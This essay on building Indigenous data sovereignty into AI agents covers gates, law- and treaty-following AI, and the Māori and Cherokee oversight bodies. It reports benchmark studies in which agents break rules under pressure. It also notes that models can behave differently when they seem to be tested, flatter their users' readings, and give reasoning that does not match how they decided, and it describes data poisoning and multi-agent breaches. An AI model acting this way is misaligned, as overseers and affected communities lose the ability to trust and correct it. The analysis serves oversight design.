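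Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for gaps in the policies of τ²-bench by examining 1,968 runs by three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3). Each model attempted each of 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times. The airline policy, for example, forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets any passenger upgrade to a better cabin. It does not say whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents allowed this and others refused.

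The outcome of seven airline tasks depended on how the agent resolved gaps of this kind. GPT-5 gave the benchmark's expected answer in 32.1 per cent of runs on those tasks, compared with 64.5 per cent on the other airline tasks. The other two models did about 5 percentage points worse on the seven tasks than on the rest. A failed run doesn't necessarily mean the agent broke a rule, since it may have made an ordinary mistake or, on the seven tasks, followed another reasonable reading of the policy. But a community that writes a rule intends one reading, and an agent that follows another can release a file the community meant to withhold.

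The retail policy also had two gaps, but neither changed any result. One was that it didn't say whether a customer could cancel an order after modifying it, but the shop's software rejected the attempt however the agent interpreted the policy. The airline's software, according to its policy, does not check whether a passenger qualifies for cancellation or compensation. Cao suggests that unclear wording does harm when the tools leave enforcement to the model. This is a hypothesis, since the airline's policy is also more complicated and two policies are too few to separate the causes. But it is plausible, and it supports putting a tribe's most important rules in the gate.

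The archive's rules have a gap like the airline's. A clan member may ask for a summary in January, and nothing forbids her from opening her own notes in July. If the agent saves the January summary as a note, she can get a winter story in summer through two permitted steps. The committee might not mind, but it should decide this once and write the answer into the policy. τ³-bench, the next version of the benchmark, fixed individual tasks instead of the policy, and ended up allowing the upgrade trick in one task and forbidding it in another.

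Agents may also break a clear rule under pressure. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) presents MAC-Bench, a test for this. To build the test, AI agents turn laws, security standards and company policies into small rules that software can check, then create simulated workplaces, with databases and file permissions, where finishing the job conflicts with a rule. Messages to the tested agent add pressure through a senior executive's authority, a deadline, a personal favour or deliberately vague wording. The test examines every step taken, because a finished report would not show that the agent had skipped a consent check.

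Zhao and colleagues report a pervasive trade-off between completing tasks and following rules in the leading models they tested. The scenarios deliberately put the two in conflict, so the result does not show how often agents break rules in routine work. It does mean that completing a task does not prove that an agent followed the rules. Someone pressing the archive for a recording might say that the tribal chair needs it for a funeral this evening. That could be true, and the model has no good way to find out, but a gate can check by telephoning a named committee member.

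*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets. In one version of each scenario the instructions demanded the result, and in the other they only created an incentive to achieve it. Violation rates ranged from 0.0 to 62.8 per cent, and most models were at 25 per cent or above. In many cases a model later rated its own actions unethical, so explaining the rules better would not have prevented all the violations. The 0.0 per cent result is encouraging, though, because it shows how much the choice of model matters. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, and some may comply more often.

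Small failure rates add up over a long task. Suppose an agent could break a rule at any of 50 steps and has a 98 per cent chance of complying at each. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole task without a violation only about 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). To reach 90 per cent, it would need to comply at about 99.8 per cent of steps. Real errors are not independent, because an agent that misreads a rule once will probably misread it again. If a misreading always affected every step of a task, 98 per cent of tasks would have no violations and the other 2 per cent would have one at every step. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases.

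Adding a gate that stops 99 of every 100 violations cuts the chance that one gets through at any step from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent, so about 99 per cent of 50-step tasks have no violation get through. These figures hold only if the gate's errors are independent of the model's. The archive's purpose test fails that condition if the agent fills in the purpose, since a model that misunderstands the request will also give the gate the wrong information. The requester should enter the purpose directly.

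Gates fail too. Suppose the archive tries out its agent on a practice collection of made-up stories, but the gate is misconfigured and connects the agent to the real recordings. The agent might come across the names of real speakers and still carry on, because its instructions described everything there as made up. An archive should therefore test its gate regularly and not rely on the model to notice when the gate is broken.

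### Agents that follow the law

A gate can enforce only rules someone has written for it. Another approach is to have the model read the law and refuse to break it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that serve their users loyally but refuse illegal actions, even when ordered to take them. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so benefits the user and the risk seems worth taking.

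Under older proposals, programmers would translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary because models can read statutes in ordinary language, look up changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents without giving the agents rights.

They think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government. Immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so preventing an illegal act matters more than punishing it afterwards. Human officials sometimes refuse an unlawful order or leak it to the press, but an agent that only obeys would do neither. The proposal is attractive for Indigenous data because governments hold much of it. For example, a law-following agent would refuse a minister's order to release adoption records that a statute protects.

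A law-following agent would help less if the relevant law were not on its list. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws agents should follow, but they put constitutional law, criminal law and basic tort law ahead of "more niche areas of law". Treaty rights in Canada would probably qualify because the constitution protects them. Tribal treaties in the United States may well qualify too, because the US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law. New Zealand's Treaty clauses are in ordinary statutes on subjects such as conservation and statistics, so a short list could easily omit them. It might also omit a tribe's own data code. *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an early version of the idea, used "laws" to mean "some defined set of human-originating rules". A tribal code or tikanga would fit that definition, but someone would still have to include it in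 the set.

The agent also needs a way to decide what a law means. O'Keefe and colleagues consider, as one option, having it predict what a court would decide, but they point out that many rules binding the executive never come before a court. This would be a serious problem for Te Tiriti, because New Zealand courts generally won't enforce it without a statute. An agent that predicted court orders would often conclude that the Crown owed nothing. Prediction would work better in Canada, where courts have derived a duty to consult from the honour of the Crown.

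O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe further difficulties. Law varies between jurisdictions, and legal texts are poorer data than they look, partly because judges often leave out some of their reasoning. Someone must also decide whether an agent interprets statutes by their wording or their purpose. An agent that follows only the wording may exploit gaps in it, while one that follows the purpose has to judge what the law is meant to protect. That is close to the contested moral judgement that following the law was supposed to avoid.

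Automatic compliance could also enforce laws perfectly, including laws that legislators never expected anyone to apply so strictly. Indigenous peoples have particular reason to worry about this. Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremonial feast of Northwest Coast peoples, from 1885 to 1951, and families kept the ceremony alive partly by holding it illegally. An agent that followed every law would have refused to help them. O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. Their answer is reasonable, but it leaves the developer to decide which laws an agent may help people break.

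They argue that AI agents should follow law rather than values chosen by a company because democratic institutions made the law. This argument is less persuasive for peoples who could not vote when a parliament passed the laws that governed them, and who are often outvoted now. A treaty has a different claim to legitimacy, because both parties agreed to it.

### Agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, narrows the idea to a designated treaty. The agent follows its user's instructions unless doing so would break the treaty. This is meant to help states trust each other's promises. If two governments agree that their AI agents will not attack each other's power grids, each wants some assurance that the other's agents will refuse an order to attack, and will not attack unprompted because it seems useful.

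The authors sketch a procedure for an agent built on a model that writes out its reasoning before acting. Suppose a New Zealand ministry asks its agent to send the hapū's 62 interviews to an overseas transcription company, and the ministry has designated Te Tiriti as the text to follow. The agent would proceed roughly like this:

1. It looks for possible breaches in the goal or the planned steps, and finds that the recordings may be taonga.
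2. It finds the relevant provision, Article 2, and lists plausible readings of it.
3. If the text leaves doubt, it consults other law and the rulings of any body set up to interpret the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and compares this with an agreed level of acceptable risk.
5. It refuses if the risk is too high, and otherwise continues.

Doing a full analysis before every action would be slow and expensive. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could use rules of thumb to decide when one is worthwhile, or reuse the reasoning of agents that faced similar cases.

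They acknowledge several technical problems. A model's written reasoning may not be how it reached its answer. In one experiment they describe, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis questioned language models about customary international law, which depends on what states do and what they regard as binding. The models described the correct method, but further questioning showed that they had relied on a general search of the literature, including reports by non-profits. Models also tend to agree with their users, so a ministry's agent might favour readings that let the ministry do what it wants. A model may also behave well when its input suggests it is being tested, but differently in actual use. Developers do not yet have a training method that reliably prevents this.

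Parties could also manipulate the sources. A network of pro-Russian websites published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence what language models learn, and in later tests leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least 33 per cent of the time. Someone could try the same method to promote a particular reading of a treaty. An agent that consulted only an authenticated set of documents would be harder to influence, though its underlying model might still have learned from such articles.

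An agent capable of legal reasoning might even conclude that the treaty does not apply to it, because it is neither a party nor an official of one. Maas and Olasunkanmi recommend that the treaty name the agents it covers. They also argue that international law should attribute an agent's conduct to the state that deploys it, without making the agent a legal person. The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach to companies in *Haida Nation*, holding that the Crown could delegate parts of a consultation to them but not its legal responsibility. By the same reasoning, a ministry would remain responsible for a breach by its software.

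### Applying the idea to treaties with Indigenous peoples

Maas and Olasunkanmi write about treaties between states and do not discuss treaties with Indigenous peoples, so the Te Tiriti example above goes beyond their proposal. Technically, though, the agent needs only a text to follow, whatever that text's status in international law. Maas and Olasunkanmi say that a non-binding joint statement would do, and that companies could write shared rules of conduct for their own agents. An AI company that Te Tiriti does not bind could therefore still build an agent that follows it.

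Some AI developers already publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that principles for AI systems have drawn on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. A developer could add the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in the same way. But the developer would choose the extracts and could remove them later, so this would not give any Indigenous people authority over the model.

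The next difficulty is that a treaty may exist in several languages. Maas and Olasunkanmi ask whether this would make agents disagree, or would help them by letting each version clarify the others. Te Tiriti is a hard case because its two texts make different promises. Suppose the ministry's agent refuses any action with more than a 20 per cent chance of being a breach. Reading the English text, it might put the chance at 10 per cent, because the ministry possesses the recordings and the hapū does not. Reading the Māori text, it might put the chance at 70 per cent, because the recordings are probably taonga. These numbers are invented, but they show that whoever chooses the text can decide in advance whether the agent acts.

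Where the Māori and English texts of the Treaty of Waitangi differ, the Māori text has the stronger claim to authority, because nearly all the rangatira (chiefs) who signed the Treaty signed that version. An agent should work from the Māori words rather than a modern English translation, which would already contain the translator's interpretation of terms such as kāwanatanga.

Many North American treaties exist only in English, although they were negotiated in other languages. In the 1850s, officials in what is now Washington State used Chinook Jargon, a trade language with a small vocabulary. US courts ask what the tribal signatories understood, so an agent that applied the ordinary meaning of the English text would be using the wrong method. The evidence for what the signatories understood is in records of the negotiations and in the tribe's own history. Some of that history may be restricted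 knowledge that the tribe would not give to the government's agent.

Interpreting a treaty raises a similar problem of control. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the usual rules for treaties between states, an interpreter considers how the parties later applied a treaty, but only when that practice shows they agreed on its meaning. For treaties with Indigenous peoples, much of the written record comes from governments and covers long periods in which they broke their promises. A model that gave weight to whatever appears most often could still mistake a century of breaches for a settled interpretation.

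Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could set their own rules of interpretation and create a body to rule on disputes. This body could also decide hypothetical cases in advance to give agents precedents to follow. New Zealand already has the Waitangi Tribunal, but its recommendations are mostly not binding and its future is uncertain. A panel with members appointed by iwi and by the Crown might be more durable if both sides agreed that their agents would follow its rulings.

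It also matters whose agent does the interpreting. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect that states will want agents that consider their own interests when several readings are defensible. Between two states with similar resources, this may roughly balance out. But a ministry might run thousands of agents while the hapū has none, and then nearly all close cases would be decided in the ministry's favour. One remedy is to resolve doubts in favour of the Indigenous party, as North American courts do. This would lead to more refusals, including some that the hapū would not have wanted.

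A better option is to let the agent's reading of the treaty stop or refer an action but never authorise one, as with a model's reading of a Label's free text. In the example, the agent would notice that the interviews may be taonga and ask the hapū before sending them. If it wrongly saw no issue, a gate controlled by the hapū would still block the transfer. The hapū would not have to trust the ministry's assurance that its agent follows Te Tiriti, which would be hard to verify from outside. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose a similar arrangement for states, in which each agent would regularly connect to a certified server that checks its legal judgements or supplies the guardrails.

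Checking each agent separately would still miss some breaches. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that when several agents share a task, each may find its own step lawful although the overall result is not. One of the ministry's agents could copy the interviews to a shared folder, a second could remove the speakers' names, and a third could send the anonymous audio to the transcription company. No single agent would have enough information to detect that the hapū's interviews were going overseas. To catch such a breach, the gate has to track the recordings from the first copy to the last and check the destination before anything leaves the ministry.

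## How Indigenous bodies approve, audit and stop AI systems

A gate protects the hapū's recordings only if somebody makes the ministry install it, tests it, and can shut the agents down when it fails. An oversight body should do this work, and it has to review each system before anyone relies on it, with the power to refuse it or limit its use. It also has to keep checking after approval, because a vendor can replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name.

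Finding a fault in a system achieves little if nobody who finds it can stop the system. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, estimated welfare recipients' incomes by averaging tax data and demanded repayment of supposed debts. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) reports that the scheme issued notices for more than $1.7 billion to about 433,000 people, using a method that was unlawful from the start. A Royal Commission found that ministers and senior officials had ignored repeated advice from lawyers, who had identified the problem but had no power to stop the scheme.

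### The Māori AI Governance Framework

On 30 October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga, the trust that works for the Data Iwi Leaders Group, launched *Māori AI Governance: A Framework for Ethical Governance of AI in Aotearoa*. It extends the trust's 2023 data governance guidance to AI. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission lists four principles:

- free, prior and informed consent for all use of Māori data
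- collective privacy rights that go beyond individual ones
- Māori authority over data, regardless of where the storage or AI processing takes place
- a ban on generative AI tools built on Māori data without Māori involvement.

The last principle is weaker than the first when read alone, because "involvement" could mean a veto or a single meeting with an adviser. A people can withhold consent, so a developer should treat consent as the requirement.

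Taken literally, though, the first principle would require consent before a program summarised a public news story in te reo Māori. Experts in Māori data governance told the Commission that agencies should first classify data by sensitivity. A clinical tool that uses identifiable records of Māori patients would then face stricter conditions than a public system trained on openly available text. This approach is more practical, but Te Hiku Media's complaint about Whisper was that a company had treated openly available Māori speech as free to take.

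According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), the trust also proposes ways to put the principles into effect, including regular monitoring for bias, clear accountability, and the ability to change or leave a system if prejudice emerges. The trust wants an open register of the algorithms that public agencies use and an independent body to monitor them.

Monitoring for bias takes more data than it might seem. Suppose a benefits tool wrongly flags 4 per cent of honest non-Māori applicants for investigation and 6 per cent of honest Māori applicants. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an auditor needs about 1,860 honest applicants in each group:

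(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,860

A national agency may have that many Māori applicants, but a single hapū probably does not. The agency could monitor the tool for years without detecting that it works badly for one hapū. For small groups, an auditor has to read individual cases and take complaints seriously. The Commission recommends a process that accepts collective complaints, even when no individual case would be serious enough to trigger action.

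Accountability means that a particular person answers for the result. The Ministry of Social Development's standard for automated decisions partly covers this. It requires an identified human decision-maker, an impact assessment before deployment, a human alternative and a route of appeal. It also bars the ministry from using one automated system to review another's decisions. The Commission calls this perhaps the most developed regime of its kind in New Zealand, but it covers only one ministry.

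A human alternative also makes it easier to stop using a system, because staff can carry on the work after someone switches the software off. The official *Māori data and AI guidance for business* on data.govt.nz likewise advises companies to have an exit strategy for a tool that proves problematic. Neither helps much if only the organisation that bought the tool can decide when to stop using it, because it would be judging its own purchase, probably after spending a lot of money on it.

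A public register would let outsiders raise the question themselves. Without one, they may have to ask each agency which AI tools it uses. In October 2025, someone used New Zealand's freedom of information law to ask Te Puni Kōkiri, the government's ministry for Māori development, which AI tools its staff could use. Te Puni Kōkiri's *Official Information Act request* (2025) contains the reply, sent 18 days later, which listed only two versions of Microsoft's Copilot. A register of approved tools would have made the request unnecessary, but to be useful for oversight it would also need to record what each tool does, what data it can reach and who approved it.

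Agencies would have to agree on what to register. According to data.govt.nz, an official review of New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, a set of voluntary promises by public agencies, found confusion about what counts as an algorithm. The Commission suggests filling the register from impact assessments that agencies already carry out, which would save work. However, the register would then omit any system that nobody had assessed, possibly including the one that most needed attention.

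The proposal for an independent monitor responds to an old complaint. In *TMR Submission on the Algorithm charter* (2020), the network Te Mana Raraunga objected that the draft charter relied on agencies to set up their own accountability processes, and asked how anyone would monitor the promise to "embed a Te Ao Māori perspective" (a Māori worldview) in algorithms. Five years later, the trust was asking the government to overhaul the charter.

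### What New Zealand has adopted since the launch

The government had put little of this in place by August 2026. The Commission was still recommending an algorithm register, a system for reporting harm from AI, and an AI safety institute to test systems. According to 1News' *HRC calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti-based approach to AI* (2026), a spokesperson for Paul Goldsmith, the responsible minister, said Goldsmith would consider the recommendations "in due course" and the government would table a response in Parliament.

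The charter also lacked an independent overseer. *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework* reports no public sign that officials had considered creating one. The government's chief digital officer had appointed an expert panel on AI, but it has no oversight powers.

The New Zealand Government's *Māori, Pacific Peoples, ethnic communities and GenAI* lists Te Kāhui Raraunga's 2023 data governance model as recommended reading for public servants. The national museum's AI policy, Te Papa (2025), recognises Māori data governance requirements, but the museum wrote it four months before the AI framework came out. According to a workshop notice in *Webinar series*, from the country's archives and records association (ARANZ), no council had implemented any Māori data governance framework.

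This fits Cabinet's general approach to AI. Taiuru (2025) explains in *The Government's AI Framework* that ministers chose "light-touch" regulation and would add to it only to unlock innovation or deal with acute risks. They preferred existing laws to a separate AI Act, and the public service framework they released was not binding.

After Australia announced a national AI agency, Tukaki (2026), in *Calls Grow for New Zealand to Establish a National Office of AI*, reported a debate in July about whether New Zealand should follow. In September Labour promised an Office of AI, an online safety regulator and tougher rules for large technology companies (Tukaki (2026), in *AI ON OUR TERMS*). A change of government might have produced a new regulator, but Luxon's National Party opened coalition talks after the November election.

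Foodstuffs South Island, a supermarket company, has gone further than most government agencies. For its trial of live facial recognition, which compares shoppers' faces with a watchlist, it consulted Te Kāhui Raraunga and applied the trust's 2023 model, although the trust had written it for public agencies. The Commission reports that this influenced how the company added people to the watchlist and how it responded when the system misidentified someone. Because the company consulted the trust and used its model voluntarily, the example does not show that Māori could have stopped the trial.

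The company had less choice about the Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025, which is binding. Its 13 rules require organisations to assess whether their use of biometrics is proportionate and to consider cultural effects on Māori. The Privacy Commissioner issued the code under existing powers. The Human Rights Commission suggests using the same powers for a code on Māori information, which is probably the quickest way to get binding rules without a new Act. However, the Privacy Act protects individuals, so collective consent might still need separate legislation.

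Accreditation is another option. Under a 2023 Act, a digital identity service may call itself accredited only after passing an assessment that includes rules on Treaty partnership. Companies don't have to apply, but the Commission says accreditation is commercially valuable, so they take the assessment seriously. The government planned to weaken the Treaty clause in this Act, among others, in 2026.

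### The Cherokee Nation's approval process

The Cherokee Nation started from a stronger position because it could give orders to its own departments. On 9 October 2024, Principal Chief Chuck Hoskin Jr. issued an executive order that created a task force on data sovereignty and emerging technology. The order (2024-07-CTH, according to Cherokee Nation's *Data Sovereignty and Governance Task Force*) had ten objectives, including a strategy for defining Cherokee data sovereignty, guidelines for buying generative AI, and an agreement on sharing data between departments.

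Starr, Bunch and colleagues, nine officials including the attorney general, the secretary of state and several heads of information technology, wrote the *Report of the Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty, and Cybersecurity Task Force*. They found that staff were already using AI note-taking apps without any assurance that the vendors would protect the data or respect the Nation's sovereignty. They recommended an AI governance committee and warned that the Nation could ultimately prohibit tools the committee had not reviewed.

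The committee would rely on a questionnaire, modelled on one that the Nation already uses for cybersecurity. A vendor would have to describe at least:

- its plan for testing and introducing the tool
- human oversight
- data sources and privacy measures
- steps to reduce bias
- any decisions that algorithms influence
- support if the tool gives bad results
- the worst realistic outcome, and the controls to prevent it.

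The last item is the most useful because it is hard to answer with general assurances. Suppose a clinic wants a note-taking app for appointments, and the vendor admits that the worst realistic outcome is a leak of patients' conversations. The committee could then allow the app for staff meetings but not for appointments. A dishonest or careless vendor could still give a reassuring answer, so the committee should ask for a trial on invented records before it approves anything important.

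Hoskin signed the Cherokee Nation's first AI policy on 21 August 2025. *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy*, an article on the tribe's news site Anadisgoi, lists the approved uses as summarising public information, brainstorming, drafting communications and writing code. The policy bans any use of AI without a quality review. The committee can approve, prohibit or limit the use of a tool, a power that the lawyers in the Robodebt case lacked.

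Approving a use with limits is often more useful than a simple yes or no. For example, a University of Waikato team built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from recordings that the speaker had given to benefit iwi, not to make money. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission describes a company's request to have the voice read school mathematics materials aloud. The team agreed but limited the licence to mathematics and required the company to pay, with part of the money going to the speakers. A ban on commercial use would have prevented children from hearing the lessons in their own dialect.

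Most members of the Cherokee committee come from inside the Nation's government. The task force proposed a chairperson, an AI governance manager, "AI stewards" and a lawyer from the attorney general's office. FedTech's *TribalNet 2025* (2025) says department leaders, rather than AI experts, make up the Nation's AI governance committees. These leaders know what a bad decision would do to a clinic or a housing office, and they work for an elected government, but they also run the departments that want the tools. None of the proposed roles is reserved for a citizen from outside the government, who might find it easier to object.

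The committee also has to review tools that predate it, which are harder to refuse than new ones because staff already use them. By the time Hoskin signed the policy, the communications department had been working with a closed AI model for a year. Other projects included research for grants, legal agents built with interns from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an AI agent for the Nation's website, and 3D-printed turtle shells to replace real ones in stomp dances, a ceremonial tradition.

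Starr and colleagues recommended a web page for citizens that shows when new technologies will arrive, explains any AI in them and describes how the Nation tests them. They scheduled a progress check for early 2026. A yearly check may be too infrequent for an AI agent. The committee should name the version it tested in its approval, which should lapse when the vendor changes the model or gives the agent access to new data.

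The Nation has refused at least one kind of technology after a formal review. Hoskin set up a task force on data centres and argued in *Cherokee Nation studies impacts of data centers* (Hoskin, 2026) for examining their effects before large projects arrived. The Nation banned hyperscale centres on its own land in August 2026. The AI committee is a different body, but the ban suggests that the government is willing to act on a task force's work even when that means rejecting a technology.

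### Cherokee speakers and decisions on language

The policy separately requires any AI application that involves the Cherokee language to have the backing of fluent speakers and incorporate their input. News on 6's *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy* describes this as a requirement that speakers review and approve the use. Hoskin said that speakers must "always be at the helm" of such decisions.

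Requiring Cherokee speakers to approve projects gives the decision to people who can detect a mistake. A department leader who doesn't speak Cherokee could approve a chatbot that produced fluent-looking nonsense. But if any one speaker can approve a project, a department can keep asking until somebody agrees. A standing panel with a quorum and a published list of decisions would prevent that, although fluent speakers are few and already have other work.

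Speakers also need to know what they are approving. Anadisgoi reports a study in which 74 per cent of participating Cherokee citizens were unfamiliar with AI or had only a surface-level understanding of it. The article does not say how many people took part or how the researchers found them, so the figure may not represent the Nation as a whole.

The figure is still a reason for caution. Anadisgoi says elders in particular need AI education because of their role in preserving the language. A speaker could approve a recording project without realising that the recordings might be used to train a voice model. Before asking for a decision, the committee should demonstrate the system in Cherokee and explain what would happen to the recordings.

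### Other Indigenous frameworks

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), edited by Jason Edward Lewis, is the earliest of the main documents specifically about AI. It came out of two workshops in Honolulu in 2019 and contains essays, artworks, prototypes and seven design guidelines. Under three of the guidelines, developers should begin with a particular community and its place, derive governance rules from Indigenous protocols, and respect data sovereignty. The contributors offered the paper as a starting point for discussion, not as a single Indigenous position.

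Many later frameworks share the paper's ideas, so it is fair to call the paper an origin of Indigenous AI design. OCAP and CARE, which set out rules about data, came earlier. The paper did not create a body that could refuse an AI system.

Karaitiana Taiuru, a New Zealand specialist in AI and Māori data, wrote *He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi* (roughly, "a person, a puppet, a shadow"). Waatea News (2026) reports that he warns companies or the government could absorb Māori data without consent, and that systems trained on global data may leave out Indigenous knowledge. He also sees uses for AI in language work and environmental monitoring.

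Taiuru's separate four-step framework is closer to a working procedure. According to ARANZ, an organisation first defines Māori data and its obligations, then engages with the communities that are its kaitiaki, then builds a system of labels that includes tapu, noa and rāhui, and finally adds principles based on Te Tiriti and tikanga to its existing rules. Engaging before labelling is sensible because communities should help decide how to label their own data, but the organisation decides whether to start the process.

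Elsewhere, the bodies with real power to refuse mostly review research. In eastern Canada, Mi'kmaw Ethics Watch reviews research involving Mi'kmaw people and knowledge. In Norway, the Sámi Parliament has appointed a committee that can give or withhold collective consent for Sámi health research. In Australia, AIATSIS, the national institute for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander studies, has a research ethics code and a committee that applies it. These bodies could review a university's plan to train a diagnostic model on Indigenous health data, but a hospital that bought the finished product might not need their approval.

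New South Wales has a rule that governments could adapt to fill this gap. Its agencies must assess their AI systems, and a state committee must review those with high or critical risk. The committee is not an Indigenous body, but a government could use the same risk threshold to send systems that affect Indigenous people to an Indigenous panel.

UN bodies can influence states but cannot approve or stop a particular AI system. The Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues advises the UN's Economic and Social Council. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The UN chose AI as the theme of the 2025 International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples. A community can cite this work when it negotiates with a government.

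| Framework or body | Legal force | Scope | Power to refuse | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Māori AI Governance Framework | None of its own | Māori data and AI, mainly in public agencies | Claims a right of consent, but no body can enforce it | A supermarket chain has used the trust's earlier data model |
| Cherokee Nation AI policy | Binds the Nation's departments | The government's own use of AI | Yes, by the committee, and by fluent speakers on language | Several tools in use by August 2025 |
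| Taiuru's frameworks | None | Organisations that choose them | No | Training workshops |
| Mi'kmaw Ethics Watch | Mi'kmaw authority, with cooperation from universities | Research involving Mi'kmaw people | Yes, for research | Reviews research, not AI products |
| AIATSIS code | Binds the institute's own research, and guides others | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander research | Yes, for research its committee reviews | Reviews research, not AI products |
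| Sámi health research committee | Guidelines of Norway's Sámi Parliament | Sámi health research in Norway | Can withhold collective consent | Reviews health studies |
| Indigenous Protocol and AI paper | None | Anyone designing AI | No | Workshop prototypes |
| UN Permanent Forum and UNESCO | Advice and recommendations | States and the UN system | No | Meetings, reports and national policy |

The power to refuse a tool or study tends to belong to bodies with a narrow scope, and the broadest documents do not provide it. These bodies have that power because others are bound to follow their decisions, not because their principles are better. The Cherokee committee can stop a tool because department heads answer to the government that created the committee, and a research committee can stop a study because universities have agreed to wait for its approval.

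### Staff, contractors and distant vendors

A tribal government has the most control over its own employees. Marketplace's *How tribal governments are exploring AI use and regulation* (2025) quotes Morris, the researcher on tribal digital sovereignty, on a small department where a staff member pastes tribal data into a chatbot to draft a grant application. The draft is good, but the chatbot's maker may be able to train on the data. The Cherokee policy encourages staff to use a secure, closed model instead. A supervisor can enforce that rule, and the network can block other chatbots on work computers.

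Once the employee has pasted the data, the tribe's position depends mainly on the vendor's terms. Morris says the model then "owns" the data. Most terms do not go that far, but permission to train on the data may do as much damage. The tribe can discipline the employee and ask the company to delete the data, but its committee cannot order the company to do anything unless a contract or law gives it that power.

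Contractors fall between the two, because the committee can make its approval a condition of payment. New Zealand's Human Rights Commission wants the government to do something similar by requiring a human rights and Treaty impact assessment before any public agency buys AI. This requirement would influence vendors more than a single iwi's would, because the government has a larger budget. Smaller nations could increase their influence by agreeing on one questionnaire, so that a vendor who refused to answer it would lose several customers.

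None of these arrangements applies to a company that sells nothing to the nation. Sophie Bradwell-Pollak, an adviser at the Commission, said in an RNZ article republished by 1News that New Zealand cannot necessarily control how overseas companies build their technology, but can decide how people use it in the country. So an Indigenous body that refuses a speech recogniser keeps it out of the nation's schools and clinics but does not remove the nation's recordings from the model.

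A vendor may also refuse to let auditors inspect its model, but the Indigenous body can still test the product from outside, as Te Hiku Media tests speech recognisers on its elders' recordings. Cherokee speakers could write a few hundred questions with agreed answers and keep them on the Nation's computers. The committee could then rerun the full set after every update. If the vendor can see the questions during a test, the committee should replace some of them each time, in case they end up in the next model's training data. When a new version does worse, the committee can switch it off in every Cherokee department that day, whether or not the vendor agrees with the result.

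## When encoding is only a gesture

The Cherokee committee can switch off a tool that gets worse. Many organisations adopt Indigenous principles without giving an Indigenous body that kind of power. Tokenistic encoding means writing Indigenous principles into a system while leaving Indigenous people no power to change, refuse or stop it. The people responsible often mean well, and outsiders can find it hard to distinguish the result from a system that does give Indigenous people power.

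### What tokenistic encoding looks like

Suppose a ministry builds an AI agent to search old recordings, including a copy of the hapū's 62 interviews. The easiest gesture is to paste the six Māori data sovereignty principles into the agent's instructions without a test for any of them. The agent could then explain kaitiakitanga and still send an interview to a transcription company. Without a definition of a breach, nobody could show that the agent had broken a rule.

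The ministry might also hire one Māori adviser and treat her approval as the approval of every iwi. *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance* (Taiuru, 2025) cites an AI Forum NZ survey in which 113 of 156 respondents included no Māori voice when designing AI. Of the 65 answers to a further question about how organisations engaged with Māori, 27 were Māori employees or contractors, 19 were Māori organisations and 16 were Māori customers. An employee may give excellent advice, but no iwi has appointed her and the organisation pays her salary.

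Consultation can also come too late. Kerri Malloy, a scholar of Native American studies, warns in Governing's *The Protection That Tribal Nations’ Data Needs* that agencies may consult tribal nations only after they have designed a system, chosen a contractor or acquired the data. By then, he writes, "consultation becomes notice". An outsider can check for this by comparing the date of the first meeting with the date of the contract.

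Indigenous words can serve as decoration. Taiuru counted at least seven non-Māori AI companies in New Zealand that use te reo Māori, at least one of them incorrectly. A Māori name can also reflect a real relationship. Ngāti Whātua o Kaipara named the Mātai data centre, which belongs to the country's electronic intelligence agency, and the agency describes the iwi as a key partner in the building work. But naming the building does not give the iwi any say over the data inside.

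An output filter is the hardest gesture to detect. Suppose a company has trained a model on the interviews, and after the hapū complains, the company blocks any answer that names one of the speakers. A demonstration would look convincing, but the model would not have changed. A differently worded question might still bring out the same stories, and the company could remove the filter at any time. The filter does some good because fewer people will see the stories, but it becomes a gesture if the company claims to have given the interviews back.

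### What New Zealand agencies have done

Māori scholars have set out many principles. *Poipoia Te Kākano Kia Puāwai* (King, Paki Paki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed writing on how to put Māori data sovereignty into practice. Of 2,413 records, 32 texts met the review's criteria, and these drew on 21 Māori concepts and practices, most often kaitiakitanga. The priorities of children and young people, disabled Māori, and takatāpui (Māori of diverse genders and sexualities) received less attention. The review doesn't measure how many working systems exist, because an author can describe a framework that nobody uses and an agency can run a good system without publishing anything.

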